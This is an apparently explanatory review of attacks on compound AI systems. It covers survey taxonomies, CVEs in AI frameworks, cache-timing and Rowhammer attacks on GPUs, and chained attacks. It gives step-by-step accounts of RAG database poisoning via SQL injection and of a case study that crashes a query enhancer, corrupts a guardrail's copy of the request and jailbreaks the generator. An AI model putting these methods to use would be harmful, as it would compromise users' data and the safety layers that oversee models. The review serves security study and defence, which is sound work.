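# Threats to Compound AI Systems across Software, Hardware and Model Layers

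## What a compound AI system is, and how the 2024 paper classifies attacks on it

A compound AI system is an application that joins several AI models with databases, tools and other software. In a customer-service assistant, for example, one model tidies up the question, a search component fetches the company's documents, a second model writes the answer and a third checks it before the customer reads it. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces the term to a 2024 post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab, in which Matei Zaharia and colleagues pointed out that better performance increasingly comes from such systems and less from single models. Chen, Ye and Wang write a compound system as a function, f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C is the set of other components, and D is the design that connects them. Fine-tuning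 a model does not make it a compound system, because it changes the model without joining it to anything.

That definition covers only the application, and Chen and colleagues deliberately leave the hardware that serves the models out of their survey. But an attacker has no reason to target only the application, since the models run on ordinary software, often on machines that strangers share.

*SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) takes a wider view, collecting and sorting published attacks and defences without running new experiments. Its title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security. The six authors came from the University of Texas at Austin, Intel Labs and the company Symmetry Systems. Their central claim is that an attacker who combines weaknesses from different layers can succeed under weaker assumptions than each attack needs alone.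 Judging that claim requires a way to tell weak assumptions from strong ones, which much of their classification tries to provide.

### One query through the pipeline

Suppose an employee photographs a cracked pump and asks the company's assistant whether the warranty covers it. In the pipeline that Banerjee and colleagues use as their running example, the query passes through four stages.

The first step is pre-processing, in which a model converts the text and the photograph into vectors (lists of numbers that capture meaning) and rewrites the request, perhaps adding a few worked examples or a prompt to reason step by step. This step alone uses three pieces of software. LangChain, a framework for building such pipelines, passes the query along. PyTorch, a package for building and running models, does the computation and relies on cuDNN, an Nvidia library, to use the graphics processor (GPU).

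An agent model, which directs the rest of the work, then searches a vector database for the warranty terms. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and gives them to a model along with the user's question. Most of the components here are data-storage software that has little to do with AI, such as Apache Spark or Snowflake, running on ordinary processors and solid-state drives.

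In the generation stage, the agent drafts an answer and calls specialist models to fill in parts of it, such as one for reading images and one for analyzing contracts. Banerjee and colleagues call these specialists a "mixture of experts", a term that more often means sub-networks inside a single model. GPUs or other accelerators store the models' weights in memory, and data moves between devices over links such as PCIe. Kubernetes, a program that manages clusters of computers, assigns work to the machines.

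The last stage is post-processing. One check tests whether the answer complies with safety rules, and another, the "grounding" check, compares it with known facts. A guardrail is the component that blocks unsafe queries or answers. The checkers are typically language models themselves, so they run on the same kinds of software and hardware as the models they check. An attacker who can tamper with the memory of a guardrail's machine can therefore interfere with the safety layer without having to write a prompt that gets past it.

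### Attacks on the model and attacks beneath it

Security engineers classify harms by which of three properties they violate. Confidentiality means only those entitled to secrets can access them. Integrity means nobody alters data or components without permission. Availability means the system keeps working for its users.

Banerjee and colleagues then divide attacks by where they act. An algorithmic attack works only through a model's inputs, outputs or training data, so it does not matter which machine the model runs on. The classic ones are these:

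- Membership inference works out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data.
- Model extraction builds a working copy of a private model, usually by querying it many times and training a new model on the answers.
- Data poisoning slips corrupted examples into the training data, to make the model worse in general or wrong about a chosen target.

A system attack targets the software or hardware that runs the model. It might exploit a bug in a library or read a side channel, which is a physical or timing trace that reveals secret data. Such attacks depend on the deployment, so the same model can be exposed on one cloud server and safe on another. Retraining the model will not fix flaws in the underlying system, such as a faulty driver.

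The classification separates attacks by method, so attacks in different categories can cause the same harm. For example, an attacker can steal a model by querying it or by reading its weights from memory. Defenders who monitor only the queries will miss the second method.

### What there is to steal, and who might steal it

Banerjee and colleagues list four kinds of asset. Training data may contain private records, and it also needs protection from poisoning. The model's weights, architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) and settings such as the learning rate are valuable property. The knowledge database must stay correct and reachable, because the system answers from stale information if the database is blocked. User queries may contain medical or financial details that the user wants to hide from both the model's owner and other customers.

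When describing the database as an asset, the 2024 paper discusses integrity and availability but not confidentiality. This omission is odd for a store of company documents, but the paper addresses it elsewhere by including those documents among the things a software bug can leak.

Six parties have a stake in a compound AI system: the hardware manufacturer, the platform owner (usually a cloud provider), the owner of the training data, the owner of the model, the user, and the developers of third-party software. Any of them may distrust the others. For example, a hospital might fine-tune another company's model on patient records in a public cloud. The hospital would worry about the cloud's administrators and about what the model might reveal, while the model's owner would worry about other tenants on the same machine. Both would depend on chips in which the manufacturer could have hidden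 a malicious circuit, and on open-source packages whose code neither has read.

Banerjee and colleagues define four levels of attacker capability, from weakest to strongest, based on what the attacker can access.

| Level | What the attacker has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote software | Access from outside, typically through a public interface | A user who gets the system to leak data by prompt injection, that is, by feeding the model instructions it should not follow |
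| Privileged software | Administrator-level control of the operating system, the firmware or the hypervisor (the program that divides a machine among tenants) | A rogue cloud administrator who reads system traces or manipulates the scheduler |
| Digital hardware | The ability to observe the hardware through software | A cloud tenant who runs a program beside the victim's and infers the model's architecture from hardware measurements |
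| Physical hardware | The machine itself | The owner of an edge device (one that runs the model on site) who restarts it and reads what remains in memory |

This ordering holds reasonably well at its two ends, since someone with physical access to the machine can usually do more than someone who can only send queries remotely. It is less reliable in the middle. A tenant who shares a processor with the victim can time its cache without administrator rights, and so reaches the third level without having reached the second. An administrator on the second level can turn on performance counters that the tenant may be unable to read. Banerjee and colleagues themselves describe privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a machine than one was given) as a route to those counters.

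An attacker's rights over the software and closeness to the hardware are better treated as two separate scales. The attacker's knowledge is a third scale, which is missing from the four levels. Many algorithmic attacks work only if the attacker knows the model's internals ("white-box" access) rather than seeing only its answers ("black-box" access).

If a combined attack requires a place on the victim's machine instead of administrator rights, its assumptions are not necessarily weaker. Whether the new requirement is easier to meet depends on the deployment. In a public cloud, an outsider may be able to rent space on the same machine, but a company's own servers usually have no space for rent.

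### Five headings from ATT&CK

Banerjee and colleagues' 2024 paper borrows from ATT&CK to describe how an attack unfolds. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK as a catalogue of how real intruders behave. A "tactic" is an intruder's goal, and a "technique" is a way of achieving it. The part that covers company networks now holds 15 tactics and 227 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The 2024 paper merges eight tactics into five headings.

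A fairly simple system attack shows how the headings work. A cloud tenant wants to learn the architecture of a competitor's model.

1. *Reconnaissance and initial access.* The tenant exploits the way the cloud provider places its customers' programs, and lands one on the competitor's machine.
2. *Resource development.* The tenant prepares by obtaining a region of memory that both programs use.
3. *Privilege escalation and execution.* The tenant's program competes with the model for the processor's cache.
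4. *Collection and exfiltration.* The tenant records execution times, which vary with the type and size of each layer.
5. *Impact.* The competitor loses confidentiality. Integrity and availability are untouched.

Laying out an attack in steps helps the defender see several places to stop it. If the provider gives each customer a separate machine, the first step fails and the rest can't happen. The layout also helps with combined attacks, because when one step requires something implausible, an analyst can check whether another weakness would achieve the same result.

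Banerjee and colleagues change the meaning of some of MITRE's headings. MITRE uses "impact" for acts that disrupt or damage a system, while they use it for the property that the attack violates. They file denial of service and wrong classifications under "collection and exfiltration", where few security analysts would look for them. They also have no heading for lateral movement, the step from one compromised component to the next, which is a serious omission for a system made of connected components.

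### The catalogue that already existed

Banerjee and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a mechanism for classifying AI attacks across the stack was "currently lacking", but MITRE already had a catalogue for AI called ATLAS. *ATLAS* (2026) gives its creation date as October 2020, and its entries for membership inference, model extraction and tampering with the hardware supply chain all date from May 2021. The claim was therefore too strong as a statement about catalogues. It is easier to defend as a statement about scoring the severity of attacks, which is the subject of the passage where it appears.

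ATLAS has also grown since then. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from MITRE's latest project with industry, wider coverage of agents and language models, and a move to monthly releases. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics, including lateral movement, which was added in October 2025 and covers intruders moving into vector databases and AI agents, among other targets. The techniques include poisoning a RAG database, planting a malicious tool for an agent to use and overwriting a software container. Many entries link to their counterparts in ATT&CK, so the catalogue already extends beyond the model to conventional software. ATT&CK, in turn, added AI-focused techniques in its October 2026 release.

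MITRE also grades each technique's maturity as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", which roughly shows how far the standard attacks have moved from theory to practice. Model extraction and training data poisoning are "realized", while RAG poisoning is "demonstrated". Membership inference is only "feasible", although it is widely studied in the academic literature. Compromise of the hardware supply chain is also "feasible", whereas compromise of AI software packages is "realized".

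The 2024 classification still adds detail on hardware that ATLAS lacks. The ATLAS entry on the hardware supply chain is two sentences long and does not describe mechanisms. Other entries cover hardware tampering only by its effect. For example, "Poison AI Model" covers direct manipulation of a model's weights without specifying how the attacker reached them. Banerjee and colleagues separate attacks on memory, on the links between devices and on the processors, and they assign an attacker level to each step. ATLAS entries have labels for maturity and for the kind of system affected, but none for the access an attacker needs. Readers need that label, even an imperfect one, to compare what two attacks require.

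### The 2026 revision

Four of the 2024 paper's six authors and a colleague from Microsoft revised the scheme in *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026), which adds safety and authorisation to the three security properties. Safety means that the system does not produce harmful or incorrect content, so it covers jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak need not leak a secret, alter a component or interrupt the service, so it does not clearly fit under any of the traditional three properties.

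Authorisation means that nobody gains access they should not have. Unauthorised access is less clearly a separate harm, since intruders mostly want it as a means to something else. The five categories also overlap, so two analysts could easily classify the same attack differently. Wrong answers are classed as a safety problem, poisoning that causes wrong answers as an integrity problem, and swapping in an inferior model as an availability problem.

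The four levels of attacker from 2024 become three classes. The remote attacker can send queries and add files that affect no other customer, but cannot see the pipeline's structure. The privileged attacker class is broader than in 2024 and now includes anyone who has full knowledge of a model or controls its training data, administers the vector database, controls the scheduler, or has hijacked the agent's tools. Knowledge of the model is new to the scheme, though it is grouped with administrator rights. The hardware attacker class combines the two hardware levels of 2024, covering both the tenant who times a cache and the person who attaches a probe to the circuit board.

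That merger loses a correct distinction from the older scheme, and the case study in *Cascade* depends on it. The attacker in the case study knows how the pipeline is built and runs programs on the same physical machine as its components, close enough to disturb their memory, but has no administrator rights and cannot touch the hardware. Banerjee and colleagues describe this attacker in prose because none of their three classes fits. The remote attacker knows less, the privileged attacker controls more, and the hardware attacker has the physical access needed to plug in a bus monitor.

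## Weak points in the software and hardware beneath the models

Banerjee and colleagues searched the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities, for flaws in the programs that compound AI systems run on. They arranged the results in a grid with rows for frameworks such as LangChain, packages such as PyTorch, and lower-level libraries and drivers such as cuDNN. The columns show what an attacker can do: leak data, tamper with it, crash the system, run their own code, or escalate privileges.

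Each cell of the grid holds exactly three entries, 45 in total. The grid is therefore a selection of examples and cannot be used to compare how common leaks and crashes are. It does show that all five effects have turned up at all three levels of the software. The 45 entries come from 42 flaws, since one flaw can do several kinds of damage. For example, a bug in a driver that divides a GPU among virtual machines appears under tampering, crashes and code execution.

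### Three ways the software fails

Many of the flaws are out-of-bounds memory accesses. A program sets aside a stretch of memory, called a buffer, for each piece of data. If the program doesn't check that a requested item is within the buffer, a request could reach item 500 of a buffer that holds only 100. A read then returns whatever lies beyond the buffer, perhaps another customer's query, and a write overwrites it. In a related flaw, called a use-after-free error, a program keeps using memory that it has already freed and that may now hold someone else's data.

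Such errors are a danger mostly in the C and C++ code that Python packages call for speed. Banerjee and colleagues blame both Python and C++ for lacking protection against them. The criticism is fair to C++, but Python checks these limits itself.

Nvidia disclosed an out-of-bounds write in Triton, its server for running models, in *CVE-2025-23319* (CVE Program, 2025). A remote attacker without an account could trigger it by sending a request, and might then steal data or run code on the server. Nvidia rated the attack as complex and fixed the flaw in version 25.07.

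Command injection occurs when a program builds an instruction partly from text that an outsider supplied, and that text contains another instruction. It doesn't require a memory error. If an assistant pastes a user's words into a database query, the user can include a command that deletes the records. In a compound AI system, the text may also come from a model, so an attacker can inject a command by getting the model to write it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites a LangChain math component that let attackers run arbitrary code through a Python function that executes text.

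Missing access control means that the software never checks whether callers are allowed to do what they ask. A 2026 flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, combined this with code injection. Langflow deliberately lets anyone run a workflow without logging in if its owner has made it public. According to the CVE Program's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026), callers could also send their own workflow containing Python code, which Langflow ran with no restrictions. The developers had fixed an earlier flaw elsewhere in the program by requiring a login, but they couldn't do the same here because public workflows are meant to run without one.

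A CVE entry shows that a flaw existed, not that a particular system is at risk. The owner may have installed the fix, or outsiders may be unable to reach the faulty part. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation of the Triton flaw when it assessed it on the day of publication in August 2025. However, the agency added the Langflow flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March 2026, five days after publication. Version 1.9.0 of Langflow contains a fix, but users must install it to be protected.

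Even an up-to-date package can be vulnerable. Keras, a package for building models, added a safe mode that stops model files from running hidden code. But Smith and Ingram point out that it still loads older files without this protection, so an attacker can supply an older file. Pickle, a common file format, has a similar weakness. In early 2024, security researchers found more than 100 malicious models that exploited it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and such models were still turning up a year later.

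### What the hardware gives away

For hardware, Banerjee and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the machine: the memory, the interconnect (the links that carry data between processors, memory and storage), and the compute units, including the small memories on the chip itself. These are some of their examples:

| Part | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Restarts the machine and reads data that lingers in the chips | Reveals weights and user queries |
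| Memory | Times how quickly rows of memory respond | Reveals the model's architecture |
| Memory | Flips bits with Rowhammer | Changes weights or queries |
| Interconnect | Connects a malicious device to the bus | Reveals or changes weights, queries and training data |
| Interconnect | Watches the pattern of memory requests | Reveals the architecture |
| Compute | Times a cache shared with the model | Reveals the architecture |
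| Compute | Reads leftovers in on-chip memory that tenants share | Reveals or changes weights, queries and training data |
| Compute | Fires a laser at the chip | Changes weights, queries and training data |

Fault injection does not always require physical access to the machine. On a shared FPGA, a chip whose circuits customers can reconfigure, a tenant can load a design that disturbs the voltage until a neighbour's model makes mistakes. Banerjee and colleagues include this example, but it contradicts their own classification. They call timing attacks "digital", because software is enough to carry them out, and say that power attacks and fault injection require physical access.

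Side channels need no bug in the software. Cache Telepathy, one of the timing attacks in the 2024 survey, recovers a model's architecture through the processor's cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data and code. The attack works because a neural network's layers consist largely of matrix multiplications. Maths libraries cut large matrices into blocks and run the same routine on each block, so the number of runs depends on the size of the layer. One version of the attack, called "flush and reload", goes roughly like this:

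1. The attacker's program loads the same maths library as the victim's. The operating system keeps one copy in memory for both.
2. The program flushes a piece of the multiplication routine out of the cache.
3. After a short wait, it loads that piece again and times the load. A fast load means the victim ran the routine in the meantime, which brought the piece back into the cache.
4. It repeats this many times to build a timeline of the victim's multiplications. Changes in the rhythm mark the boundaries between layers, and the number of runs within each layer indicates its size.

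If the library handles 100 rows at a time, a layer that takes eight runs has between 701 and 800 rows. An attacker who knows that designers often choose 768 has a good first guess.

The timeline gives the shape of the model but not its weights. Banerjee and colleagues note that attackers can use the shape to mount membership inference or model extraction attacks that assume inside knowledge. For a model whose design is already public, the attack gains nothing. (Their table lists cache timing as a breach of integrity, which looks like a slip, since their text describes it as a leak.)

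### Rowhammer, from ordinary memory to GPUs

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and the rows are grouped into banks. To read anything in a row, the chip must open the whole row and copy it into a buffer that the bank shares. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. Opening a row also makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster, which Rowhammer exploits.

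1. The attacker looks for rows in the same bank by reading pairs of addresses in turn and timing them. A pair in the same bank is slower, because opening one row closes the other.
2. The attacker hammers memory that belongs to their own program, to find cells that flip easily.
3. By requesting and releasing memory in a careful order, the attacker gets the victim's data to land on one of those cells.
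4. The attacker opens a neighbouring row over and over, bypassing the caches. If enough charge leaks out before the next refresh, the bit flips.

The attacker never writes to the victim's data, so ordinary access rules don't prevent the attack. Many memory chips include a defence called target row refresh, which tracks the rows that a program opens most and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers get past it by also opening many decoy rows, until the tracker no longer records the row used in the attack.

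Researchers have studied Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory since 2014. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to make it work on a separate graphics card with its own memory. Nvidia hides how addresses map to rows and banks, so they worked out the layout by timing memory accesses. Reading GPU memory also takes about four times as long as reading CPU memory, and they measured a refresh period of only 22 milliseconds on their card, so a single thread was too slow to flip any bits. Running many threads in parallel raised the rate fivefold, to nearly 500,000 row openings per refresh period. A flip needs only about 12,000 openings of the row next to the victim, but most of the total goes to decoy rows.

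Lin and colleagues found eight bit flips across four memory banks on an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card with GDDR6 memory. They report on the project's website that a single flip cut one image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, and that all five classifiers they tried fell below 1%.

One bit can do this because of how computers store the weights. The models used a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. The exponent sets the power of two to multiply by, and its top bit is worth 16. Flipping that bit from 0 to 1 therefore multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the layer's output.

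The five models were all image classifiers, and most were small by current standards. Later work has mostly overturned the 2024 claim by Banerjee and colleagues that many large models resist bit flips. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, cite attacks that broke language models with three flips, and in one case with a single flip in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B. They also cite an attack that jailbroke a model with fewer than 25 flips. Their own method uses fewer than 50 flips to make a model give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question, with little effect on unrelated questions. They add that models with 8-bit integer weights are harder to break, because a flipped integer stays between −128 and 127.

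These results show how few flips would be enough, but they don't measure how easily an attacker could produce them. Guo and colleagues assume an attacker who knows all the weights, works out which bits matter, and can flip them with Rowhammer. The number of available flips matters a great deal because real memory flips only in weak cells, and an attacker with eight weak cells on a card has little choice about which bits to hit.

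### Why error correction fails at three flips

GPUHammer assumed that the card's error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits that let memory repair or detect a small number of bit flips. Nvidia's July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), cited the finding that ECC stops the attack. Lin and colleagues agreed at the time, since every flip they had seen was a single-bit flip. Turning ECC on reduces an A6000's memory by 6.25% and its speed when running models by up to 10%, which gives cloud customers a reason to leave it off.

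The code on these cards corrects one flipped bit and detects two. The smallest code with that ability stores a single bit as four copies, so the only valid patterns are 0000 and 1111. When the memory reads anything else, it picks the nearest valid pattern. Suppose it stored 0000:

| Bits flipped | Pattern read | Nearest valid pattern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | 0000 | Correct repair |
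| 2 | 0011 | A tie between 0000 and 1111 | Alarm |
| 3 | 0111 | 1111 | Wrong "repair", no alarm |

Three flips look the same as one flip in a different valid pattern, so the memory flips the fourth bit as well and reports a successful correction. Practical codes store far more data, but their valid patterns can also differ by only four bits, so they can fail the same way.

Getting several flips so close together requires many flips overall. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, achieved this by opening the row next to the victim more often than the decoys. Earlier GPU attacks had opened both about equally often, which wasted most of the effort. CPU attackers had long avoided this, but GPUs merge repeated requests for the same data, which evened the pattern out again. Lin and colleagues found a way to stop the merging. They also found that target row refresh acts much less often on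 these cards than their group had assumed in its earlier attacks.

With ECC off, the new attack caused 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards: the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The paper reports this as 500 to 23,500 times more than earlier GPU attacks, but those ratios compare its most vulnerable card, the A5000, with an A6000 in the earlier work. The gain was smaller when GPUHammer and the new attack ran on the same cards, ranging from 143 times as many flips on the A5000 to 2,602 times as many on the A6000.

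Those flips included 387 pairs close enough together that ECC would not have corrected them, and two triples, both on the A5000, that it would not have detected either. Lin and colleagues could test ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. The other three GPUs were in cloud machines whose provider gave no way to turn ECC on.

With ECC on, hammering four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, about one an hour. Each one kills every program running on the GPU and forces a reset. Lin and colleagues estimate that an attacker could keep a cloud machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day this way. They also found one triple flip. As the theory predicts, the card flipped a fourth bit and logged the result as a successful correction.

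Double and triple bit flips both let an attacker take over the host computer. Like the earlier GPUBreach, the attack targets the GPU's page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory. A corrupted entry can give an ordinary program access to memory that belongs to the system. A triple flip raises no alarm, so the attacker can take their time. A double flip raises an alarm, but the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before it shuts down, and the final steps of the attack take less than one.

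The double-flip route worked only with the IOMMU off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, and many Ubuntu systems leave it off by default. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), Nvidia now advises customers to turn on both the IOMMU and ECC. That should block the double-flip route as Lin and colleagues carried it out. The triple-flip route would remain, but they found only one triple flip across four banks.

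With ECC on, the takeover worked on only one of the four cards, the A6000, after about four days of preparation and with the attacker's program running alone on the card. With ECC off, it worked on all four and took 0.6 to 1.2 minutes. The Next Web wrongly reports that it worked on all four with ECC on. The crashes are the only harm demonstrated against another user of a shared GPU with ECC on.

The Next Web gave 15 November 2026 as the release date for the attack code. The paper, written for a conference that opened that day, says only that the code "will be available", and it is unconfirmed whether the release went ahead.

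### Which memory is affected

Every card that produced flips in the *GPUThor* tests used GDDR6 memory and came from Nvidia's Ampere generation. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the 4090, which has GDDR6X memory, on the A30, which has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or on several newer cards with GDDR6. They also found none on the 3080 Mobile and the A10, which use the same processor designs as the vulnerable cards. The processor design alone therefore doesn't determine whether a card is vulnerable, and differences between memory chips may explain the results. These tests were lighter, covering one gigabyte per card with patterns tuned for other hardware, so a different pattern might still cause flips. The Next Web also lists GDDR7 among the memory types without flips, but the paper's list includes no GDDR7 card.

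HBM matters most here because Nvidia uses it in data-centre cards such as the A100 and H100. Banerjee and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had already demonstrated Rowhammer on the HBM "widely used in latest GPUs". The claim holds for memory chips tested on their own. *GPUHammer* cites tests in which bits in HBM2 flipped after about 20,000 row openings, but those tests used a special rig that gave the experimenter direct control of the memory. An attacker has to work through the GPU and its defences, and neither Toronto study produced a flip that way, on an A100 in 2025 or on the A30 in 2026.

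Lin and colleagues argue that a triple flip would still allow a takeover on the A100 and later server cards, because their error correction has the same limit. Newer memory such as HBM3 and GDDR7 adds more error correction inside the chip, which probably hides single flips. Other researchers have bypassed this kind of protection on DDR5, the current memory for ordinary computers.

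## How attacks on different layers are combined

Every attack requires certain conditions, such as the attacker being able to write to a database or knowing a model's internals. Banerjee and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper that the result of one attack can satisfy a condition of another. For example, an attacker without permission to write to the database might exploit a software bug to write to it anyway.

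But exploiting the bug has its own conditions, which the whole chain must also meet. Suppose the attack on the database needs query access and write permission, {q, w}. Exploiting the bug needs query access and an unpatched server, {q, v}, and gives the attacker w. The whole chain then needs {q, v}. It requires v instead of w, which helps the attacker only if v is easier to obtain. Banerjee and colleagues write of powerful attacks with "minimal assumptions", and whether a chain fits that description depends on how the conditions it adds compare with those it removes.

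### Poisoning a database without permission to write to it

The 2024 paper's clearest case builds on two published attacks on RAG: PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, and ConfusedPilot, which four of the paper's six authors helped write. In both, the attacker plants a false document in the knowledge database and the system repeats it to users. The attacker doesn't have to touch any model, because the system is designed to retrieve documents and write answers from them.

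Both attacks need a way to get the document into a source the system draws on. PoisonedRAG can use a public source such as Wikipedia, but only if the system draws on it. Administrators usually control what enters a company database, and Banerjee and colleagues propose bypassing them with SQL injection, which is command injection aimed at a database. Researchers have found SQL injection flaws in LangChain.

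For the assistant that answers questions about pump warranties, the chain would go like this:

1. The attacker, who can only ask questions, sends one that leads the software to run a database command.
2. The command stores a new document stating that the warranty excludes cracks. The attacker words it like the questions employees tend to ask, because the search looks for text with a similar meaning.
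3. An employee asks about a cracked pump. The search returns the false document, and the model bases its answer on it.
4. If the grounding check takes its facts from the same database, the answer passes.

Instead of write permission, the attacker needs an unpatched flaw that allows writing as well as reading. The 2024 paper's catalogue, however, lists its LangChain example under data leaks, not tampering. *Cascade*, the 2026 follow-up, cites a different LangChain flaw for the same chain. The software's database account must also have permission to write, which a system that only answers questions doesn't need. The command has to reach the database that the search uses, and the new document needs a vector or the search won't find it.

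Neither paper reports how often the chain works. When all these conditions hold, though, anyone who can type a question can change the answers that everyone else gets.

### The other 2024 cases

In the model extraction case, the attacker uses hardware traces of a private model to choose the architecture of the copy they train. To collect the traces, the attacker needs a program on the victim's machine, or equipment close enough to measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions. Banerjee and colleagues write that the attack requires only remote query access, but this is true only of the training step.

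An algorithmic step can also help a hardware attack. The attacker works out which bits of a model matter most, then uses Rowhammer to flip them. This has a larger effect than flipping bits at random, but it usually requires a copy of the weights. A more recent paper, *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), aims to remove that requirement.

The remaining case uses a malicious package to improve a timing attack. Someone who times a model from outside gets a noisy record and has to guess where each layer begins. A malicious package in the victim's software could mark the boundaries by triggering an interrupt at the start of each layer. But a package that runs inside the model's program could probably read the layer sizes directly. Combining the two attacks makes sense mainly when the package has no other way to send data out, for example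 in a sandbox without a network connection. *Cascade* uses a malicious package more directly, to send users' queries to the attacker's server.

Banerjee and colleagues go on to discuss new attacks on compound systems "qualitatively", which means that they reasoned them through and did not build them:

- The attacker installs a fake grounding check and flips bits in the component that chooses between specialist models, so that poor answers get through.
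- A memory bug redirects a coding assistant to a malicious program generator, whose code leaks the data of whoever runs it.
- The attacker adds a chip with a hidden circuit to the pool of machines, then steers a private model onto it to copy the weights.
- A remote user exploits a flaw in a framework to gain administrator rights, then turns on performance counters or gets a program placed beside the victim's.

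An attacker who can install a fake grounding check already controls much of the pipeline, and the hidden circuit attack requires both physical access and control of the scheduler. The attack through administrator rights is the most plausible because it starts from query access and requires only a kind of flaw that is found regularly.

### A chain carried out on a real GPU

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) chained attacks to get from an ordinary user's program on a graphics card to full control of the host computer. They used an RTX A6000, as in GPUHammer. GPUHammer could only damage another user's data, but GPUBreach uses a bit flip to change the GPU's page tables.

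1. *Find weak cells.* The attacker hammers the card's memory in advance. In six memory banks, Lin and colleagues found 34 bit flips, nine of them in positions that would be useful inside a page table.
2. *Get a page table onto a weak cell.* The driver keeps page tables away from user data until their reserved region is full. Filling it in the obvious way would take about 256 GB of data, far more than the card holds, but the team found a way to do it with 1 GB. They could tell when the driver created a new region, because with memory almost full, the driver had to move other data out first and the delay was measurable.
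3. *Flip the bit.* One entry in the attacker's own page table now points to the wrong place. The attacker retries until it points to memory they control, then gets the driver to put another page table there. By editing that table, they can reach all of the GPU's memory.
4. *Cross to the host.* The edited entries can also point to the computer's main memory. Even with the IOMMU on, the GPU can reach a few areas there, including the buffers that it uses to send messages to its driver. The driver doesn't properly check these messages, so a false length makes it write past the end of a buffer. From there the attacker can gain administrator rights over the whole machine.

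The bit-flipping step worked in 44% of 50 attempts, and the attacker can repeat it. Gaining control of the GPU's memory took 17 seconds on average, not counting the search for weak cells, which took about three hours per usable flip.

An attacker who controls a GPU can steal or sabotage the models running on it. Lin and colleagues copied a language model's weights from a running server. They also changed a single instruction in Nvidia's maths library, which cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80% to about 0.1%. This left the weights intact, so checking them would not have revealed the attack.

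The last step is the best evidence so far that chains can weaken assumptions. An attacker can exploit bugs of this kind only by controlling what a device sends to its driver. Thunderclap, an earlier attack, did this with a custom device attached to the victim's computer. GPUBreach does it with bit flips, so the attacker needs to be able to run a program on the GPU instead of having physical access. Far more people can run such a program, including every customer who rents a share of the GPU.

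For this chain, Lin and colleagues assumed that error correction was off, as it was by default on the A6000 and A4000 machines they checked at two cloud providers. In *GPUThor*, they later removed this condition for the A6000. The final step also needs information about where the operating system keeps its data, which they assumed an attacker could get through other side channels. On two further cards, they tested the host takeover with simulated bit flips because they saw no real ones there.

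GPUBreach links a hardware weakness to a software weakness. It doesn't use an algorithmic attack, so it can't show that a chain through all three layers works.

### Cascade's search for chains

In *Cascade*, Banerjee and colleagues try to cover all three layers. They collected 100 papers on algorithmic attacks, 100 CVEs in AI software, and an unstated number of hardware attacks. They sorted the attack steps in this collection by the security property each one violates and the kind of attacker it requires.

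To use the collection, a tester describes the pipeline, the attacker's goal and the attacker's capabilities. A language model then proposes a sequence of weaknesses, such as a crash followed by a bit flip. The framework selects specific attack steps that suit the pipeline, tries them and feeds the failures back to the language model. It stops when a chain of attack steps works or time runs out. It can also add a step that raises the attacker's level of access, for instance from remote user to administrator.

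Automating the search is sensible because nobody can check every combination of several hundred steps by hand. But the paper doesn't report how many chains the search produced, how many of them worked or whether it did better than a human expert with the same list. One of its example chains adds more difficulty than it removes. Membership inference normally needs only queries and the computing power to train imitation models. The chain avoids the training by reading the model's confidence scores off the wires between components, but to do this the attacker must attach a device to the victim's machine.

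The main case study concerns a pipeline with three protections. A query enhancer rewrites each request, which tends to spoil jailbreaks because they depend on exact wording. A guardrail blocks unsafe requests, and the generator (the model that writes the answer) has its own training to refuse them. The attacker deals with each in turn:

1. They crash the enhancer through a code injection flaw. Pipelines often treat rewriting as optional, so requests then go through unchanged.
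2. They corrupt the guardrail's copy of the request in memory. The generator has a separate copy, so the guardrail approves a different request from the one that the generator receives.
3. They jailbreak the generator with text added to the end of the request.

### What the success rates measure

Banerjee and colleagues report success rates of 57% to 77% for this attack, depending on the method used against the guardrail. They did not get these figures by running the whole chain. They multiplied three numbers, for example:

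0.973 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.654

The 0.973 probability of flipping the bit comes from another research group. *Cascade* describes no Rowhammer experiment of its own. For fault injection, it cites PyTorchFI, a software tool that changes values inside a running model. This is a reasonable way to study the effects of a fault, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker could cause one.

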